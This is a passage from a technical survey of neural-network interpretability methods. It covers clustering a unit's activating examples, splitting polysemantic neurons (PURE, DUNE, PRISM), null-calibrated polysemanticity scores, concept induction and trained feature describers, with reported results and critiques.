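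De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 texts generated for a feature may show a single facet of it. If the generator has produced only texts about chemical compounds, no selection rule can add a passage about genes. In contrast, a thousand photographs found by search may show several facets, even if the ten that activate the unit most strongly show only one.

This explanation is plausible because the reward depends on how well each text matches the direction, so eight near-copies of a good text receive the same reward as eight different texts with the same score. Activation maximisation has a similar weakness. The success rates also fit this explanation. With one attempt, the generator and the language model that had seen collected passages each activated a feature about 83% of the time. With eight attempts, the generator succeeded on 89% of features and the language model on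 95%, so the generator gained less from the extra attempts.

But the selection experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because it only compares different choices from the same 64 texts. The generator may have produced several facets that the describing model failed to combine. The test also favours collected texts because the judge's unseen passages came from the same kind of web text, and because the 16 collected passages contained nearly twice as many tokens as the 16 generated ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the reverse test, with generated texts as the unseen examples. A more direct test would be to sort a feature's activating passages into facets by hand and count how many of them appear among its 64 generated texts.

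Changing the reward would be another way to test it. *MAEMM*, the code for an earlier version of the generator, includes an optional bonus for texts that match the direction but otherwise produce different activations. The bonus increased diversity by about 11% and lowered cosine similarity by about 2%. If the Vendi score rose by the same proportion as diversity, it would go from 2.2 to about 2.4, still below the 2.9 for collected texts. The bonus also needs a safeguard, because the generator can otherwise get it by producing nonsense.

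### Why the two tests give different results

The generator did very well when a judge had to recognise a concept and poorly when a description had to predict which passages activate a feature. These results are compatible because recognising a concept takes much less information than predicting activations. The judge only has to pick the right candidate out of ten, and one typical example is often enough for that. A description has to cover every kind of input that activates the feature, including kinds that none of the examples show.

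Suppose that a unit responds to all 100 dogs in the earlier collection of 1,000 animals, but a generator produces only pictures of spaniels. A judge choosing between "dogs", "horses" and eight other species would be right every time. A description written from the same pictures might well be "spaniels". It would match only 10 of the 100 dogs and none of the other animals, which gives a detection accuracy of (0.10 + 1.00) / 2, or 0.55. The judge could also choose wrongly if "spaniels" were among the candidates.

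The tests also used different kinds of directions, which probably explains why collected texts did badly on the first test, with concept directions, and well on the second, with SAE features. Even the passage most similar to a concept direction in 10 million tokens may match it poorly and be about something else. SAE features are easier to find in a collection because the autoencoder learned them from the same kind of web text, and most of them are active in many passages. A researcher studying such a feature can therefore use generated texts to get a quick idea of the concept and collected texts to see how broad it is. If hardly any collected text matches a direction, the generated texts may be the only good examples, and a description based on them is likely to be too narrow.

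## Sorting the examples into groups

In a large dataset, several kinds of text often activate the same unit. A single label for all of them tends to fit only some of the examples, or to be so vague that it would fit most other text too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. A model used to describe neurons labelled one of them "text describing software development and troubleshooting". That neuron activates on code for styling a web page, but also on a line of dialogue about a fight and a passage saying there were no secrets on Main Street. The label scored only 0.64 in a test of whether it predicts which new passages activate the neuron.

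If a researcher sorts the examples into groups before labeling them, each group can have its own label. The unit in the earlier example that responds to spaniels and trucks would then get the labels "spaniels" and "trucks" instead of "things". But sorting can also put unrelated examples together or separate examples that activate the unit for the same reason.

A program sorts examples by measuring the distances between lists of numbers that represent them, as it does when choosing a varied set. The numbers can represent what an example looks like or is about, or how the network computed the unit's activation for that example. The researcher has to choose one of these representations and a rule for turning distances into groups.

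### Two rules for forming groups

The most common rule, k-means, requires the researcher to fix the number of groups, k, in advance:

1. Place k centres among the examples, for instance at random.
2. Assign each example to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no example changes group.

K-means always produces k groups. If k is 2 and the unit responds to three concepts, at least one group will contain examples of more than one concept. If the unit responds to only one concept, k-means will still split its examples into two groups.

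HDBSCAN finds the number of groups from how densely the examples lie. It gradually raises a density threshold, and the areas that remain above the threshold split into separate regions. A region can become a group if it holds at least a minimum number of examples, and examples in sparse areas stay outside every group. The researcher sets this minimum size instead of the number of groups, and a smaller minimum usually produces more groups.

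### Grouping images by content

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) sorted into groups the 100 images that most activated a neuron in a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier. It represented each image by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in that layer, each averaged over the image.

The program starts with every image in its own group and merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a chosen threshold. It then runs k-means with the resulting number of groups, drops images unlike the rest of their group, and discards groups of fewer than five images. The average of a group's activations, scaled to length one, is its concept vector. This vector is a direction in the layer, so a researcher can study it as a new unit.

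Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its images showed a net-like pattern. The program separated the apples from the sports scenes and discarded the nets because there were too few. Images generated for the apple concept vector showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and those for the sports concept vector showed large green areas like playing fields. Images generated for the neuron itself were hard to interpret. The separation looks clean partly because the program kept only 52 of the 100 images. The discarded nets may have been a rare third concept.

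The threshold determines how fine the groups are. Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures, which the program divided into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral. At a higher threshold, the program merged the two groups. Either grouping is acceptable, because divers and coral can count as two concepts or as facets of one.

O'Mahony and colleagues also asked eight people, three of them experts, to find the odd one out among images for concept vectors from the first eight neurons. All eight answered all four questions correctly, and they agreed with the offered labels 97% of the time. The test was small, but using the first eight neurons avoided choosing only the best results.

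### Grouping text by content

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* describes a similar procedure for language models, with a separate model to represent the text:

1. Run web text through the language model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and take 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of the unit's average activation.
2. Convert each excerpt into an embedding of its meaning.
3. Sort the embeddings into five groups with k-means.
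4. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active words marked, and have it write a label for the group.

Five groups will be too many for some units, so PRISM also measures how similar the five labels are. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, almost every label mentioned units of time, which suggests a single concept. Another neuron received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had listed it as possibly having only one meaning.

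To test a label, a language model writes ten texts that include the concept, and the program compares the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUC, is the share of pairs (one text with the concept and one random text) in which the text with the concept activates the unit more. A useless label should score about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The table compares PRISM, on about 60 units from each model, with earlier methods that write one label per unit.

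| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels did much better than the single label, but the best of five attempts would beat a single attempt even if all the labels were equally good on average. To show how large this effect is, the paper includes a check in which each neuron received labels written for other neurons. These labels scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65, which was as good as the single-label method.

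The best correct label still scored 0.20 higher than the best irrelevant one, so at least one of the five usually describes something that activates the neuron. The average of 0.65 is less encouraging, because all five labels should score well if the neuron responds to all five concepts. Some labels may score badly because the test averages activation over a long text, which could hide a strong response to a single word. Others may describe a topic that the excerpts in a group share but that is unrelated to the activation.

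The results also depend on which excerpts go into the groups. Excerpts from the top quarter of activations gave the same scores as excerpts from the top 1%. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, the best label scored 0.69 and the average was 0.53, hardly better than the irrelevant labels.

PRISM did worse on SAE features, and for one of the two autoencoders the average label scored below 0.5. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. As printed, it gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature is often exactly zero on both texts, so a label can score below 0.5 without being misleading.

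The human check in this study was even smaller than the one by O'Mahony and colleagues. One co-author labelled the groups for six units without seeing the machine's labels, and rated how varied each unit's concepts were. The ratings correlated well with PRISM's measure of label similarity, but this is weak evidence because only one person rated only six units.

*NeuronScope* groups the conditions in an explanation rather than the examples themselves. A language model first reads the passages that most activate a neuron and drafts a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. The program then splits this draft into single, testable conditions and clusters them by meaning. Each cluster gets its own description, which a language model revises several times to improve its score.

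On average, the program found about five clusters per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Each cluster contains statements about the examples rather than the examples themselves. If the first draft omits a kind of passage, no later step can recover it, and a wordier draft may produce more clusters. The main experiment doesn't test the sorting, because it compares the full program with a version that has the same clusters but no revisions. The revisions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

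### Where content is a poor guide

Two images can activate a unit for the same reason and still look very different. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which are irrelevant to the unit but make the images seem less similar. Cropping each image to the part that activates the unit removes much of this content.

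Unit 271 of ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. Cropping doesn't help here, because a program that compares how the crops look still puts the windmills in one group and the dogs in another. The labels "toy windmills" and "dogs" would then both leave out the triangular shape.

An alternative is to compare how the previous layer produced the activation. Suppose a unit adds up the activations of a dog unit, an ocean unit and a brightness unit, with weights (2, 2, 1). A bright picture of a dog gives these units the activations (1, 0, 1), and a bright picture of the ocean gives (0, 1, 1). The unit's activation is the same for both:

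2×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 3 for the dog, and

2×0 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 for the ocean.

The separate terms of each sum make up the picture's contribution vector, which is (2, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 2, 1) for the ocean. The cosine similarity of these vectors is

(2×0 + 0×2 + 1×1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.2,

which is low enough to suggest two groups, even though the activations are identical.

Contribution vectors also leave out irrelevant content. Suppose the previous layer has a fourth unit, for grass, whose weight is 0. A dog on a large lawn gives the activations (1, 0, 1, 3), while the original dog gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and the ocean (0, 1, 1, 0). If we compare these activations directly, the original dog has a similarity of 0.43 to the dog on the lawn and 0.5 to the ocean, so it seems closer to the ocean. The two dogs have the same contribution vector, (2, 0, 1, 0), because the grass adds nothing to the activation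 of the unit being explained.

This works only if different concepts activate the unit through different combinations of units in the previous layer. If a unit in the previous layer already responds to both dogs and oceans, the contribution vectors for dogs and oceans may be the same, and the program will find one group. Conversely, if one unit in the previous layer detects dogs facing left and another detects dogs facing right, the program may find two groups for what most people would call one concept.

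### Separating the routes

PURE calculates each contribution by multiplying the activation of a unit in the previous layer by the gradient of the studied unit's activation. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the 100 images that most activated each unit in a late layer of three ResNet image classifiers, then sorted the contribution vectors with k-means, usually into two groups. This separated images of lipstick from images of boars for one unit, and printed letters from orcas for another. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units seemed to have clearly separate groups.

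To score the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the images and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text. PURE's groups were better separated than those from the method of O'Mahony and colleagues, which compares activations across the whole image, and nearly as well separated as groups that another vision model formed from the crops.

But CLIP compares content, so PURE scores worse on this test when it correctly keeps windmills and dogs' ears together. Dreyer and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different or what the model treats as different.

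PURE also makes mistakes. For one unit, many of the images that activated it most strongly showed lacewings, a kind of insect. The lacewing images had such similar contribution vectors that they formed one group and all the other images went into the second. Two groups were also too few for some units that seemed to respond to three concepts.

PURE leaves the unit itself unchanged and only assigns each image to a group. Bağcı and colleagues go further with DUNE, which replaces the unit with several subunits, one for each group:

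1. Collect the places in images where the unit's activation is highest. For the main experiment, this meant 400,000 places per unit.
2. Calculate the contribution vector for each place and scale it to length one, so that only the route matters and not the strength.
3. Sort the vectors with HDBSCAN. If there is only one group, leave the unit as it is.
4. Average the vectors in each group, giving more weight to those that clearly belong there.
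5. Divide the unit's weights among the subunits. If some groups clearly rely on a weight more than the others do, only their subunits receive it. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

In the example, the dog group relies on the weight from the dog unit and the ocean group on the weight from the ocean unit. Both rely equally on brightness, so they share its weight. The subunits therefore have the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5).

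| Picture | Dog subunit | Ocean subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ocean (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Dog by the ocean (1, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The two sets of weights add up to (2, 2, 1), so the subunits' activations always add up to the original activation, and the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, and replacing them with the approximation usually changes the network's results.

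The subunits in the example aren't perfectly separate, because the shared weight still gives the ocean subunit an activation of 0.5 for the dog. The program chooses a margin for each unit, which determines how readily DUNE assigns a weight to some groups instead of sharing it.

### How well the subunits do

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision model. They adjusted the settings to produce an average of eight groups per unit, so that the total number of groups matched the number of features in the autoencoders they compared DUNE with.

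The coherence score in the table, which goes up to 100, measures the similarity of the 100 images that most activate a unit. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all the test images. For the judges' score, three models that take images as input compared the nine images that most activate a unit from one method with the nine for a unit from another, and chose the more coherent set. The last column gives DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images after each method replaces the layer.

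| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Comparisons won | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 78.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.3% |

DUNE had the highest coherence and prediction scores, but the judges preferred Semi-NMF, an older method that describes each activation vector as a sum of recurring patterns. Semi-NMF loses a lot of information, as the drop in accuracy shows, so it is a poor substitute for the layer even if its examples look coherent. The judges ranked DUNE first on another vision model of the same size, but on a larger version of DINOv2 they preferred two of the autoencoders.

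The unchanged accuracy is useful to anyone who wants to modify the network, but it doesn't show that the groups are right, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original would preserve the function, even a random one. Bağcı and colleagues also tested random divisions and versions of DUNE that group the examples differently. The judges' ranks here cover only these five versions.

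| What the program groups | Rule | Coherence | Prediction | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | None | 35.71 | 13.42 | 4 |
| Contribution vectors | k-means | 52.67 | 35.56 | 2 |
| Contribution vectors | HDBSCAN | 64.85 | 34.09 | 1 |
| Raw activations | k-means | 78.57 | 27.30 | 5 |
| Raw activations | HDBSCAN | 80.08 | 25.68 | 3 |

Dividing the examples at random barely changed coherence, so having more units doesn't explain the improvement by itself. HDBSCAN did better than k-means on coherence and in the judges' assessments, while k-means did slightly better on prediction.

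Grouping raw activations gave by far the highest coherence, but the coherence score is biased toward this method because it compares images using the same activations that formed the groups. On prediction, which doesn't have this bias, contribution vectors did clearly better. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the versions with raw activations also build their new units in a different way.

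Changing the network gives better evidence that the groups affect its output. Bağcı and colleagues looked for the subunits that made an image-captioning model mention an object, such as a cake, and set their activations to zero. At one setting, this removed the object from 54% of the captions, and the captions kept 67% of the other objects they had mentioned. At similar removal rates, the captions kept 60% of the other objects after changes to features of the best autoencoder, and 41% after changes to the original units.

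The number of groups DUNE finds is not a reliable count of a unit's concepts. With 60,000 places per unit instead of 400,000, the average fell from eight groups to four. With 400,000 places and a minimum group size of 750 instead of 1,000, it rose to more than eleven. Even with 60,000 places, DUNE divided 673 of the layer's 768 units. Some of those divisions probably separate facets of one concept.

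The results for language models are mixed. In Gemma, DUNE divided the neuron with the software label into 24 subunits, including one for discussions of whiteness as a social category, one for the opening lines of scripts and one for font settings. Each is much easier to label than the whole neuron. Across the layer, labels for the subunits scored 75.9 at predicting activity on new text, compared with 62.1 for labels for the original neurons, but the best alternatives reached 80.7.

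In another test, a judge had to find the one passage that didn't belong with four activating passages. The judge was right 20.8% of the time for DUNE, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 32.3% of the time for the best alternative. DUNE scored low partly because its subunits are slightly active on a lot of text. When the test used only passages that activated a subunit to more than 75% of its maximum, DUNE's score rose to 38.3%, still below the 42.6% for one of the autoencoders.

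Bağcı and colleagues list several other limits. DUNE works on layers that compute weighted sums but not yet on attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. It treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may represent the same concept. Subunits can have negative activations, which are harder to interpret. No measure directly captures whether a unit represents one concept that people understand, so all of these scores are substitutes for such a measure.

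### Groups that are not there

A program can report well-separated groups even when the examples have none. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each example, it uses the average distance a to the other members of its group and the average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 if an example is much nearer to its own group than to any other. If the examples are spread evenly along a line, there are no groups, but when k-means cuts the line in the middle, the average score is still about 0.63. A unit that responds to round objects of every size might produce such a line, and someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the unit responds to two concepts, small round objects and large ones.

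One safeguard is a null comparison, which means running the same procedure on data without the structure in question. If the score is about as high on that data as on the original data, it is not evidence of real groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar when they had annotators look for patterns in random sentences.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, build this safeguard into a score for how clearly a unit's examples fall into groups. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit in ResNet-50, convert them into CLIP embeddings, run k-means with two to five groups, and keep the number that gives the best silhouette. They then measure the silhouette, how closely the groups match the dataset's classes, and how clearly each group matches one text label rather than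 several.

Each measure has its own null comparison, repeated 20 times. For the match with classes, for example, the program shuffles the group labels among the patches, which breaks any link between groups and classes. It then calculates

z = (real score − average null score) / standard deviation of the null scores,

and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. A score no better than the null gives 0.5, and a score two standard deviations above it gives 0.88. The index is the product of the three numbers, so a unit at chance level on all of them gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

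The calibration compares a unit's silhouette with the silhouettes of examples without groups. A unit with a silhouette of 0.63 gets only 0.5 for the silhouette part of the index if those examples also average 0.63. It gets 0.88 if they average 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

But the null comparison that Gupta and Kumar describe for the silhouette can't do this. They rotate all the embeddings together by a random angle, which leaves every distance the same, so the line's silhouette is still 0.63. Every unit should therefore score about 0.5 on this part, whether or not it has groups. Yet they report that the silhouette perfectly distinguishes real units in the last block of layers from null data, so their program may not have done what the paper describes. A more suitable comparison would use random points from a single cloud with the same overall spread as the real embeddings.

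The comparison for classes is sound, but it doesn't test whether the unit responds to different features in each group. Toy windmills and dogs belong to different classes, so groups that separate them would pass even if the unit responds to triangles in both. Multiplying the parts is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a unit at chance level on one part can still reach almost 0.5 overall, four times the chance level for the whole index.

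Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in the last block of layers than in the one before it. Most of the high-scoring units in the last block had two or three groups. But the ranking of units was unstable. Rankings from 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of 0.42. For the measure that uses text labels, rankings from before and after replacing the text part of CLIP with another version had a correlation of 0.21. The index may therefore be more useful for comparing layers than for deciding whether a particular unit responds to several concepts.

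In a final experiment, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring units and replaced the patch that most activated each unit in an image. A patch from the same group raised the activation, while a patch from the unit's other group lowered it. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. But both groups consist of patches that strongly activate the unit, so a patch from either group should have kept the activation high. The patch from the other group may have lowered it because it clashed more with the rest of the image. Showing the patches on a plain background would test this explanation.

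## Naming what the examples in a group share

Once a program has sorted a unit's examples into groups, each group needs a description. This is hard because the examples in a group usually share several properties, and the unit may respond to only some of them. For example, photographs of huskies pulling sledges show dogs, snow, harnesses and daylight. To find out which of these the unit responds to, the describer needs contrasting inputs that have some of the same properties but don't activate the unit.

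In this table, the first three pictures activate a unit and the other three don't.

| Picture | Activates the unit | Dog | Snow | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | No |

Someone who sees only the first three pictures could describe the unit as responding to dogs, to snow or to dogs in snow. The other three pictures rule out the first two answers. A simple score for a description is its coverage, the share of pictures that it classifies correctly:

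coverage = (activating pictures that fit + other pictures that don't fit) / all pictures.

"Dog" scores (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67, "snow" scores 0.83, and "dog and snow" scores 1. "Person" also scores 0.67, although one of the activating pictures has no person in it. The result depends on which contrasting pictures are available. Without picture 6, "snow" alone would score 1, and there would be no reason to add "dog" to the label.

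### Choosing from a list of concepts

The earliest automatic methods chose a label from a fixed list. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) describes a 2017 method, Network Dissection, that compares the parts of a picture where a unit is active with the parts that a second model has labelled as a given concept. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended this matching to labels combined with "and", "or" and "not", such as "dog and snow".

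These methods work only if the right concept is on the list. Some use the 20,000 most common English words, which include few specialised terms.

### Concept induction

Concept induction searches a much larger pool. The program receives a positive set of inputs, a negative set and a hierarchy of background concepts, and looks for logical expressions that are true of the positive set and false of the negative set. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia to study a layer of 64 neurons in a network that classifies photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. People had already labelled the objects in these photographs, and the program looked up the labels in the hierarchy. A typical expression is true of pictures that contain a table and a bed.

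Dalal and colleagues tried three ways of forming the positive and negative sets. In two of them, the positive set held every photograph that reached at least half of the neuron's maximum activation, and the negative set held either all the other photographs or only those with zero activation. In the third, the positive set held every photograph with an activation above zero. The choice made little difference. For neuron 5, all three searches returned words like "ceiling", "chair", "floor" and "lamp", which fit almost any furnished room.

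To check the words, they downloaded about 200 Google images for each word and ran the images through the network. Of the 29 neurons tested, 11 were active on more than 90% of their images and 10 on around 1% or fewer. Even the high figures are weak evidence, because the test had no images of other concepts for comparison. All 29 neurons had been active on more than half of the original photographs, and a neuron active on nearly everything would pass the test with any label.

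Later versions improved both steps. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) leaves a gap between the sets, with positives at 80% or more of the maximum activation and negatives at 20% or less. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the same cut-offs to a different network and dataset. They retrieved up to 100 Google images for each label and used them to check it in two stages:

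1. Run 80% of the images through the network, and confirm the label if at least 80% of these activate the neuron.
2. With the remaining images, test whether the neuron's activations are significantly higher than for images retrieved with other labels.

The first stage confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those also passed the second. In the second stage, 95% of the crosswalk images activated the "crosswalk" neuron, compared with 23% of the images for other labels. The "fence" neuron also passed, but it was much less selective. All of the fence images activated it, but so did 79% of the images for other labels.

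These checks are lenient. The published medians suggest that an image counts as activating a neuron if its activation is above zero, far below the 80% cut-off for the positive set. High coverage is also easy to achieve when the negative set is large. All 32 labels had a coverage of at least 0.89, but with 10 positive and 490 negative images, a concept that appears in none of them would score 0.98.

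Six of the 32 neurons were labelled "snowy mountain", which is close to one of the ten scene classes the network had learned. The label may be right for all six, but it doesn't explain how they differ. Another neuron was labelled "broccoli, cheese". The program can only use the names of objects that people labelled in the photographs, so a neuron that responds to a texture or a camera angle will get the name of an object that tends to appear with it.

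Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that a method for explaining networks should itself be easy to explain. Concept induction is easier to explain than language models because anyone can trace why the program preferred one expression to another.

### Free descriptions

A language model can describe examples without a list of concepts. Hoang and colleagues credit MILAN, from 2022, as the first method to generate descriptions of neurons in image networks. It needed training data in which people had described marked regions of images. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 from the text that activated them. Most current methods for text work similarly, including Delphi, which marks the active words in each excerpt.

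Hoang and colleagues adapted this approach to images, adding a first step that looks for a coherent subgroup. Their program converts the pictures that activate a neuron most into CLIP embeddings, then chooses a fixed number of pictures so that the two least similar ones are as close together as possible. It shrinks the chosen pictures, arranges them in a grid and asks GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, what they have in common.

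They added the subgroup step partly because GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the pictures shared no single identifiable concept. It also gave vague answers, such as that the image showed a variety of objects in different settings. Listing such answers in the prompt as bad examples made them less frequent.

A tight subgroup makes a clear answer more likely, but the answer can be too narrow because the program may discard pictures that would have corrected it.

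Hoang and colleagues use contrast only to test the finished description. If the description is "golden retriever", their program generates pictures of golden retrievers and of sibling concepts, such as Pembroke corgis, and compares the neuron's activations. Pictures of other animals would be a poor contrast because neither a neuron for golden retrievers nor one for corgis would respond to them.

### Which pictures to show

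*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop study by Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), tested these choices on SAE features from three kinds of image: computer-generated faces, tissue samples and satellite pictures. GPT-4.1 described each feature, then used the description to predict which unseen pictures activate the feature. The scores below combine the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of activating pictures it found. Guessing would score 50, and 100 is perfect.

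Showing 24 activating pictures instead of one raised the score on all three datasets, from 48 to 61 for faces, from 64 to 68 for tissue and from 63 to 70 for satellite pictures. Most of the gain came from the first eight pictures.

The best activation range depended on the dataset. Drawing pictures at random from the top 20% of activations worked best for faces, while the top 60% worked better for tissue pictures and the top half for satellite pictures. Taking only the pictures with the highest activations lowered the scores on the tissue and satellite datasets by about six points, partly because such pictures are often outliers. For example, a feature for pale staining may be most active on an empty slide.

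Hoang and colleagues' subgroup method scored 64 on faces, 64 on tissue and 65 on satellite pictures. Random selection from the best range scored 65, 70 and 71, so choosing similar pictures did not help on any dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because Meissen and colleagues also showed contrasting pictures, which the original method does not use.

They tried several sources for the contrasting pictures. To find similar real pictures, the program altered a picture's embedding to weaken the concept, then retrieved the closest real picture. To make generated pairs, it drew two versions of a picture meant to differ only in the concept.

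| Contrasting pictures | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real pictures (better of two versions) | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Similar pictures did worse here than random pictures or none at all, although they were the most informative contrast in the example with the dogs in the snow. Meissen and colleagues suggest that this is because real pictures that differ only in one concept are rare. A similar picture may differ from the activating ones in several irrelevant ways, and the describing model may mistake one of those differences for the concept.

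Generated pairs worked best for faces, where a program can remove a hat or glasses without changing the rest of the picture. It is much less clear what should replace the water in a satellite picture of open water. Random contrast is therefore a sensible default, although its improvement over no contrast on tissue was too small to distinguish from chance. It mattered more for a smaller describing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose score on faces rose from 52.9 to 66.9.

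Some of the remaining error does not come from the describer. For facial attributes with known names, generated descriptions scored 85 to 88, and the correct names scored 88. SAE features scored lower, possibly because many of them have no simple name.

### Training a model to describe units

In most of these methods, nothing tells the describing model whether its description was right. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use the feature's activations as feedback. Their describer receives the feature's direction rather than examples, in much the same way as De Schamphelaere and colleagues' text generator. Training has several steps:

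1. The describer learns to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models have described features from activating text.
2. It writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature.
3. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the program records the feature's highest activation on them.
4. The program pairs the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower, and trains the describer to prefer the better one.
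5. The describer repeats steps 2 to 4 once, starting from its improved version.

The table shows how often texts written from a description activated the feature, in two layers of each model.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 28% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 34% | 56% | 58% |
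| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 28% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 38% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 16% | 19% | 27% |

SAEExplainer learned from the default descriptions and far outperformed them, so the feedback helped. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions was much smaller, about three to nine percentage points before rounding.

For one feature in Llama, the describer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications" after the imitation stage, and none of the texts written from this description activated the feature. The final description mentioned the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text written from it activated the feature.

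But the feedback doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. If the feature responds to shipbuilding in any country, a description that mentions only the Royal Navy will still produce texts that activate it. The table has the same weakness, because it only uses texts written from the description. He and colleagues also found that their descriptions of different features were more distinct from each other than Neuronpedia's. This could mean their descriptions are more precise, but overly narrow descriptions would also be more distinct. Scoring them on a broad sample of real activating text would help settle this.

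In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also give a language model the feature's direction, but they don't use activations as feedback. They train the model only to reproduce Neuronpedia descriptions, after filtering out the less reliable ones. The best version was trained on 48,000 features. A judge found that its descriptions of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's 52%, 81% and 56% of the time on three test sets. Without this training, agreement was below 3%.

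These figures measure agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions, which can be wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model wrote "forever". In the texts that activate this feature most, activation always peaks on "forever", so the trained model's description is probably better. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for love and coffee together, the model wrote "love of coffee", which suggests that it can combine meanings and doesn't just recall a stored phrase for each direction.

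Describing a feature from its direction takes far less computation than searching a large text collection, but it gives the reader no examples to check. A set of examples is still useful as evidence for or against the description.

### Names that are broader than the examples

Even a good description of the examples may fit many inputs that don't activate the unit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this with SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Their inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, so they could list every token that activates a feature.

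One study picked 120 pairs of features that are active together much more often than chance, and examined the set of tokens that activate both features in each pair. For each set, it showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a sample of 30 tokens from the set and 30 from outside it. The outside tokens had similar lengths and frequencies, so the model couldn't use those to tell the two groups apart. The model then wrote a rule of at most 20 words and, in a separate query, used only that rule to identify which unseen tokens belonged to the set.

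The rule worked well on the unseen tokens for 37 of the 120 sets. Some of these sets are conjunctions, like the dog in the snow. For example, one feature responds to names from the ancient world, such as "Hadrian", and another to words for outdated things, such as "archaic". The tokens that activate both are words about ancient times.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they could recover the sets from the 37 rules that describe them. Their procedure recovers each set exactly, as the overlap of a few features, when it is given the set's tokens. To test the rules, they collected all the tokens that each rule accepts and looked for the smallest single feature active on at least 70% of them.

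| Tokens compared with those the rule accepts | Share that the rule accepts | Share of accepted tokens included | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.73 | 0.41 | 110 |
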